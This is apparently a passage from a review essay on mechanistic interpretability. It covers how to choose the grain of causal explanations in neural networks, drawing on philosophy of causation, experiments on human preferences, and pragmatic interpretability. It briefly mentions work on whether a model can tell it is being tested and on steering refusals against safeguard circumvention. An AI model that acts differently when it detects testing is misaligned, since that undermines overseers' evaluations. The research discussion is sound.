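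Whether this would expose a parasite depends on how we decide what result to expect. Suppose a model wrongly answers 81 to 27 + 64, while a parasite correctly encodes the carry. If we work out the expected carry from the question, swaps with the parasite succeed and don't reveal the error. If we infer it from the model's answer, 81 implies that there was no carry. The parasite's value doesn't match, so the method correctly flags the answer as wrong. In the second case, a variable that the model never used would predict its mistakes well, so success at predicting errors doesn't prove that the model uses the variable.

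### Whether the three criteria can detect a parasite

Testing stability on new inputs doesn't reliably detect parasites. Sutter and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B sentences such as "The breakfast was impressive and rewarding" and asked for the sentiment. They trained a map to change the sentiment according to whether the subject was food or entertainment. On nouns and adjectives not used in training, swaps between the two topics still raised the likelihood of the intended sentiment relative to the other by a factor of about 37.

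Testing on new names exposed the arbitrary non-linear maps fitted to untrained networks, because those maps relied on memorized cases. A parasite also works on new words without relying on memorized cases, because one of its directions reliably separates food from entertainment and the other reliably controls sentiment.

Allowing only swaps that lead to states the model can reach on its own may not help much either. The gender parasite moves the model's state for a singular subject toward its state for a plural one, and the model enters states like that whenever it processes a plural subject.

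Proportionality and specificity also fail to rule out the parasite if we calculate them from the same swaps. Suppose half of the swaps introduce a masculine subject and the verb is then always singular, while the other half introduce a feminine subject and the verb is then always plural. The parasite scores 1 on both measures.

The scores change if we intervene on the two directions separately. In the thought experiment, changing only the gender neuron never affects the verb, so on a mixture of singular and plural subjects, gender has a specificity and proportionality of 0 to the verb's form. Woodward's rule about separate variables also supports putting gender and number in different variables, since they can occur in any combination.

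However, we can't reject every variable that can be divided like this. A real feature may also be spread over several directions that researchers can set separately, and, as Wu and colleagues argued, some of those directions may have no effect. The important difference is whether the model's state moves along the direction that controls the verb when nobody intervenes. It does when a real subject changes from singular to plural, but not when the subject changes from a man to a woman, so in Waters's terms, gender isn't an actual difference maker for the verb.

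Sutter and colleagues saw this difference when they plotted the two coordinates of their maps. For genuine number agreement, singular and plural subjects lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs. For the gender parasite, masculine and feminine subjects were separated, but both lay in a region where the output didn't change. The plot for the carry variable looked like the one for the gender parasite.

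A simpler check is to swap the whole layer at the subject's position. Copying it from "The woman next to the counter" into "The man next to the counter" should leave the verb as "is", because both sentences take a singular verb. If copying only part of the layer changes the verb to "are", the effect probably comes from how we chose that part. This check is less useful for addition, because copying the whole layer can copy the source's digits as well as its carry.

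## Whether the right grain depends on the purpose

Swapping a whole layer can show that the model doesn't use a particular variable, but when the model uses several variables at different grains, swapping can't show which of them belongs in the explanation. Some researchers think the network itself determines the answer, while others think it depends on what we want the explanation for.

### One decomposition or many

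Williams and colleagues point out that interpretability researchers often write as if every network had one correct set of parts. They quote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), which describes the goal as "carving neural networks at their joints". Ayonrinde and Jaburi give a reason to expect such joints, arguing that neural networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract. If so, an explanation that matches this structure is better than one that doesn't, whatever we want it for.

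Williams and colleagues prefer explanatory pluralism, the view that science often needs several models of the same system for different aims. A biologist can treat the firing of a neuron as a single step, or ask how ion channels produce it. Both explanations describe mechanisms, and neither is more real. Similarly, one decomposition of a network might be best for controlling its outputs and another for detecting deception. Feature splitting would then be a normal result of examining the network at different resolutions, rather than a sign that researchers have yet to find the right dictionary.

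The biological example is about how far to open a black box, which is a different question from how finely to describe a cause. Splitting a base64 feature into features for letters and digits doesn't show how the original feature works. Also, two of Paulo and Belrose's dictionaries differed only in their random seed but shared fewer than half of their features. Different aims can't explain that, so at least some of the variety comes from the method.

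### A longer list of virtues

Another option is to use more criteria. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, start from two published explanations of the same network that contradict each other. To choose between such rivals, they collect "explanatory virtues" from four traditions in the philosophy of science. These include:

- **Accuracy:** the probability that the explanation gives to the data already collected.
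- **Fruitfulness:** the probability that it gives to data collected later. Usefulness on a practical task is one kind of fruitfulness.
- **Co-explanation:** how much better it accounts for several observations together than separately.
- **Simplicity:** the number of things it mentions, the length of its description, or the length of the shortest program that produces it.
- **Lawfulness:** whether it appeals to general principles about neural networks.

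Suppose an explanation gives a model a 50% chance of answering each of two riddles correctly, but implies that the model will get both right or both wrong. If the model gets both right, the explanation gave that result a probability of 0.5, instead of the 0.25 it would have if the answers were independent, so its co-explanation is 1 bit.

They also want explanations to be hard to vary, which means that no small edit should improve

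log(accuracy) − complexity.

If an exception for one odd input takes 12 bits to state and improves the fit by only 5 bits, we should leave it out.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi define virtues as signs that an explanation is true, so their list of virtues is most useful for choosing between explanations that contradict each other. It is less useful for choosing a grain, because explanations at different grains can both be true, as with "the target was red" and "the target was scarlet." Simplicity could still be a reason to prefer one, but its three measures can rank the explanations differently, and the list doesn't include weights for trading one virtue against another.

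### Explaining something to a particular listener

Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025), in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, start instead with a person who has asked why something happened. An explanation is good if it helps that person make better decisions:

goodness = expected reward after the explanation − expected reward without it.

The rewards don't have to be practical. They can also stand for a general ability to predict or control the effect.

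Their account reproduces the preference for "red" over "scarlet" in Yablo's pigeon example. Bob saw the pigeon peck at a scarlet target and wants to buy more that it will peck at. The shop sells scarlet, crimson and blue targets. Bob thinks the pigeon might peck at scarlet only, at scarlet and crimson, at scarlet and blue, or at all three. He gets 1 point for buying exactly the right set and 0 otherwise. If he considers the four possibilities equally likely, his expected score is 0.25.

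In fact, the pigeon pecks at scarlet and crimson. Alice knows this and can give either explanation truthfully:

1. Taken literally, "because it was red" leaves two possibilities, scarlet and crimson or all three colors. "Because it was scarlet" doesn't tell Bob whether any other color would work.
2. Alice chooses the true statement that will help Bob most. If all three colors worked, she would say "because it was colored".
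3. Bob knows this. When he hears "red", he rules out all three colors and buys scarlet and crimson. When he hears "scarlet", he assumes that Alice would have said "red" if crimson worked too, so he buys only scarlet.

"Red" therefore has a goodness of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, and "scarlet" has 0 − 0.25 = −0.25. "Because it was scarlet" is true, but it leaves Bob worse off than no explanation.

The result depends partly on vocabulary. Harding and colleagues note that no single word means "scarlet or blue". If that phrase is too much trouble to say, Bob can't conclude from "scarlet" that blue doesn't work. This matters for neural networks because many groups of activations have no short name.

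The ranking can reverse for a different listener. Suppose Carol already knows that the pigeon pecks at scarlet and crimson but not blue. She saw it peck but couldn't see the target, and she has to order matching paint. The two shades are equally likely, and she gets 1 point for choosing correctly. She learns nothing new from "Because it was red", so that explanation has a goodness of 0. "Because it was scarlet" raises her expected score from 0.5 to 1, so it has a goodness of 0.5. Harding and colleagues accept that the best explanation may lack some of the usual virtues when a listener has unusual beliefs or goals.

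An engineer repairing a language model could be in Carol's position. If she already knows that the model answers "Scar" because it represents the main character as Simba, telling her so again won't help. She may need to know which activations to change. Carol's case shows that the most proportional cause isn't always the most useful one to mention, although "red" is still the proportional cause of the pecking regardless of who hears the explanation.

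When Alice doesn't know what Bob wants, Harding and colleagues assume that he wants general control over the effect. In their "manipulation game", Bob chooses one variable to change before he knows the circumstances. His score is the probability that changing it will change the effect.

Suppose a house burns only if it has a thatched roof and there is a drought. If droughts occur 80% of the time and 10% of roofs are thatched, changing the roof makes a difference 80% of the time, and changing the drought only 10%. Alice should therefore mention the roof. If either cause alone is enough to start a fire, the roof matters only when there is no drought (20% of the time), while the drought matters whenever the roof isn't thatched (90%). In that case, she should mention the drought. Harding and colleagues cite experiments in which people choose causes this way.

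Two redundant units in a network are like the second case. The value of mentioning one is the probability that the other is off.

Harding and colleagues present this game as an account of why stable causes are useful. But they note that, for variables with two values, the score matches a standard measure of average causal strength. Two causes can have the same average strength but differ in stability, so the game can't explain why anyone would prefer the more stable one.

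### Experiments on stability

People do have this preference. Vasilyeva, Blanchard and Lombrozo (2018), in *Stable Causal Relationships Are Better Causal Relationships*, told 182 participants about imaginary species and minerals. In one story, lizard-like animals called zelmos got sore antennas about 40 percentage points more often if they ate a certain plant. Participants then saw separate results for zelmos that drank salty water and those that drank fresh water. In the stable version, the plant raised the risk by about 40 points in both groups. In the unstable version, it raised the risk by more than 80 points in the salty-water group and had almost no effect in the fresh-water group.

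The average effect was about the same in both versions, but participants agreed much less with "eating yonas causes their antennas to become sore" when the relationship was unstable. This difference was large, with a partial η² of 0.48 (roughly, the share of the otherwise unexplained variation in ratings that stability accounted for).

A second experiment, with 393 participants, tested whether people had objected to the unstable claim only because it covered fewer animals. It varied whether the necessary circumstance held for 30%, 50% or 70% of the population. People still preferred stable relationships (partial η² of 0.17), and the size of the preference didn't reliably depend on how common the circumstance was.

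The third experiment used a more realistic story. Its 201 participants read that a year of folate supplements had doubled average bone density. Some read that the increase occurred with both variants of a gene (the stable version), and others that it occurred with only one. Participants didn't know which variant they had. Those who read the stable version agreed more that folate increases bone density (a difference of 0.51 standard deviations) and were more willing to consider taking it (0.42). They weren't significantly more interested in a free brochure or in joining a trial.

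### Experiments on compression

Kinney and Lombrozo, in *Building compressed causal models of the world*, tested how much detail people want. They measure the cost of leaving out detail as lost information:

information lost = I(effect; detailed cause) − I(effect; compressed cause),

where both terms come from interventions on the cause. The same formula covers two kinds of compression. If we merge states of a cause, a small loss means that the compressed cause is still proportional. If we leave out a background condition, a small loss means that the relationship is stable.

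In the first experiment, 450 participants read about the Bricofly, an imaginary insect whose larvae may develop blue wings. They read that 1% of larvae did so in a cold tank and 70% in a warm, dry tank. The figure for a warm, humid tank was 70%, 85% or 98%, depending on the participant's group. Participants rated how good it would be to include claims such as "a warm tank causes blue wings" and "a warm, humid tank causes blue wings" in a summary of the findings.

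| Blue wings in a warm, humid tank | Information lost by omitting humidity | Claim with the higher average rating | Participants who rated "warm" higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0 bits | "Warm" | 36% |
| 85% | 0.01 bits | No significant difference | 21% |
| 98% | 0.06 bits | "Warm, humid" | 10% |

A second experiment, in which 483 participants rated the compressed claim first, produced a similar pattern of ratings. A third, with 458 participants, tested whether people instead choose the cause with the greatest contrast between its presence and its absence, but ratings followed information loss. Across the three experiments, Kinney and Lombrozo found no consistent difference between merging states and leaving out a background condition.

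The preference for compression was fairly weak. Even when humidity made no difference, only 36% of participants rated the shorter claim higher than the longer one. Kinney and Lombrozo also cite earlier work in which people explaining a single event preferred concrete details that didn't help predict it, but they treat explaining a single event as a different task from summarizing a general pattern. For neural networks, their results therefore apply more directly to "how does the model answer riddles like this?" than to "why did it say 'Scar' just now?"

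Their theory also accounts for purpose, because it defines the value of lost information as how much worse a person's best decisions become after compression. Suppose a pharmacist has two types of one headache drug, which help 90% and 70% of patients, and two types of another, both of which help 1%. If she wants to stock every medicine that helps at least half of patients, she only needs to know which drug each medicine contains. If her standard is 80%, she also needs to know the type, because otherwise she has to treat the two types of the first drug alike and will be wrong about one of them.

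For someone who only wants to predict the effect, the value of lost information equals the total information lost. Kinney and Lombrozo report that participants' preferences fitted their theory in all six studies, three of which were about decisions. The studies had 2,364 participants in total. *Constructing Causal Stories* (2026), by Tobias Gerstenberg and colleagues, reports three experiments supporting the idea that people build causal models focused on information relevant to their goals.

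### What preferences show about norms

These experiments show which explanations people like, but not which ones they should like. Ayonrinde and Jaburi similarly distinguish the virtues of explanations from the properties that scientists value. Harding and colleagues rely more on ordinary judgments, which they treat as data that a theory of explanation must fit. But a theory that fits those judgments perfectly could still lead us to choose explanations that mislead people about neural networks.

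A preference is better justified if we can show that it helps the person who has it. Vasilyeva and colleagues treat taking folate as equally worthwhile in both versions of their story, because the average benefit was the same. But in the stable version folate doubled bone density, while in the unstable one it had a roughly even chance of tripling it or doing nothing. If the first gains in bone density matter most to someone's health, they are right to prefer the stable version, but someone who cared only about the average would have no reason to. The experiment therefore supports stability as a norm for some purposes, but not all.

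The participants were also members of the public reading short lists of results. A better test for interpretability would be to give people explanations of the same network at different grains and measure how well they can repair the network or predict its behavior.

### Stating what a claim covers

An explanation's purpose includes which cases it should cover. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) points out that interpretability researchers usually want to draw general conclusions but can only study particular models. Researchers in other fields define a population and try to study a representative sample, but in interpretability it is often hard to say which population a study is about or why its models are a good sample.

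Researchers also need to say why their experiments support their causal claims. *Position* (Lin and Liu, 2026) uses the term "identification assumptions" for the conditions under which a result supports a causal claim. Researchers who use activation patching, for example, assume that the patch doesn't activate a dormant pathway. Those who use sparse autoencoders assume that the dictionary recovers the features the model uses. A high faithfulness score doesn't show that these assumptions are true.

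Lin and Liu want researchers to list their assumptions, test at least one, and say how the conclusion would change if it were false. They examined ten well-known papers and found that none had a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed them partially. Five treated a score such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim without stating what else had to be true. They chose the papers deliberately, so these figures don't show how common the problem is. Their larger check of 30 papers is weaker evidence, because the two reviewers saw only titles, abstracts and publication details and couldn't have seen a section on assumptions if there was one.

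Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, ask researchers to specify the quantity they want to know, the interventions their claim covers, and the set of explanations their evidence can't tell apart. For example, if changing some activations makes a model refuse a request, this shows that the intervention changes refusals under the tested conditions. It doesn't show that these activations are the only mechanism for refusal, or that the intervention will work on new attempts to get around the model's safeguards.

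An explanation shouldn't distinguish between possibilities that the evidence can't separate, so the evidence limits how fine its grain can be. In the Pythia copying experiments, for instance, node-level scores couldn't support claims about particular connections.

Researchers can test claims about what a model would have done on a prompt by running the same prompt again with a specified change to the activations. Joshi and colleagues say these claims are largely impossible to verify without controlled supervision, which is too pessimistic about explaining behavior on a single prompt. Verification is difficult when the claim is about a concept, such as "if the model had recognized the request as harmful", because researchers may not know which activations to change.

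*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) warns against assuming that a mechanism found in a model also exists in the scientific domain the model was trained on. The mechanism can suggest hypotheses about that domain, but scientists still have to test them independently.

### Judging explanations by measurable tasks

Pragmatic interpretability makes purpose central. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025), who heads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, explained why the team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer models completely. It now measures progress on proxy tasks, which are measurable stand-ins for a larger safety goal. Nanda's example was Anthropic's work on whether a Claude Sonnet model can tell that it is being tested, where simple activation steering worked better than complex methods.

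*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a written version of the proposal, recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting, steering, probing and reading the model's written reasoning, and developing more complex ones only if these fail. Researchers can still follow their curiosity for a limited time, but they should then check their findings on a proxy task.

Researchers could use proxy tasks to compare explanations at different grains without agreeing on a list of explanatory virtues. If a coarse description helps people repair a model as well as a list of neurons does, the extra detail isn't needed for that repair.

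One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that nobody could have predicted how the most important scientific breakthroughs, such as Newton's and Darwin's, would be useful. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* adds that researchers who measure progress by task scores end up pursuing the scores instead of understanding. Both are reasonable worries about how to fund a whole field, but weaker objections to testing a particular explanation on a task.

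A more direct problem is that success on a proxy may not carry over to the real goal. A steering vector could change a model's behavior in a test but fail in ordinary use. Joshi and colleagues argue that causal assumptions help by letting researchers say when a result should carry over. Whether it does is partly a question of stability, so researchers who judge explanations by tasks still need to consider stability.

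### Whether purpose makes the criteria unnecessary

If usefulness decides which explanation is best, perhaps we can calculate usefulness directly and ignore proportionality, stability and specificity. Kinney and Lombrozo's value of lost information seems to do this.

But to calculate it, we have to know how the effect changes when we intervene and which circumstances alter the result. Proportionality and stability describe these facts. We also rarely know a person's goals well enough to write down a reward for every decision. The criteria are most useful then, because they identify causes that are likely to help with many decisions.

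The objection is right that the criteria need information that only a purpose can supply:

| Purpose | What to measure | What to vary |
|---|---|---|
| Repair one model | The faulty answer, and answers that should stay the same | Wording of the prompt |
| Predict one model's behavior | Its answers, or whether they are right | Inputs, including unfamiliar kinds |
| Generalize across models | Behavior that the models share | Random seeds, sizes and training data |

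**Repairing one model** depends most on specificity, because an engineer wants to change one answer to a particular alternative and leave the rest alone. Yavuz's groups of 12 neurons are poor explanations of riddles in general, but they could be good places for a repair because they have little effect on other questions. However, patching them may mainly damage the old answer. Swapping "Texas" features for "California" ones is closer to what the engineer needs because it produces a specific new answer.

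The criteria may still leave a tie, as when two separate groups of neurons allow the same repair with the same side effects. The engineer can use whichever group is easier to change, but the tie would matter to someone who wanted to know which group the model normally relies on.

**Predicting one model's behavior** depends more on stability. We could always predict an answer by running the whole model, so explanations are useful here only if they take less computation or reveal something the answer doesn't, such as whether the answer is likely to be wrong. In Huang and colleagues' price-range task, stability is a clear reason to prefer the variable located by intervention to the probe, which became much less reliable when the currency changed.

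Choosing prediction as the purpose doesn't settle how much detail to include, because the best grain can differ between users. In the Bricofly experiment, including humidity doubles the number of conditions from two to four and adds 0.01 or 0.06 bits of information about wing color. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much work the extra detail makes for the user. A computer could track thousands of such conditions, but a person checking a model by hand couldn't.

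An explanation meant to **generalize across models** can't name individual neurons, but how abstract it should be depends on which models we include. For the networks with constant attention that learn modular addition, we may be able to say how the logits depend on the distance between the two numbers. If we add networks with ordinary attention, where this dependence is much weaker, we have to leave that detail out or state it separately for each type of network.

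An explanation can sometimes cover more models without losing detail. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* discusses the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which predicts that larger models trained on more data will develop more similar representations. If their mechanisms also become more similar, a detailed explanation might hold across many large models even though it fails across a few small ones.
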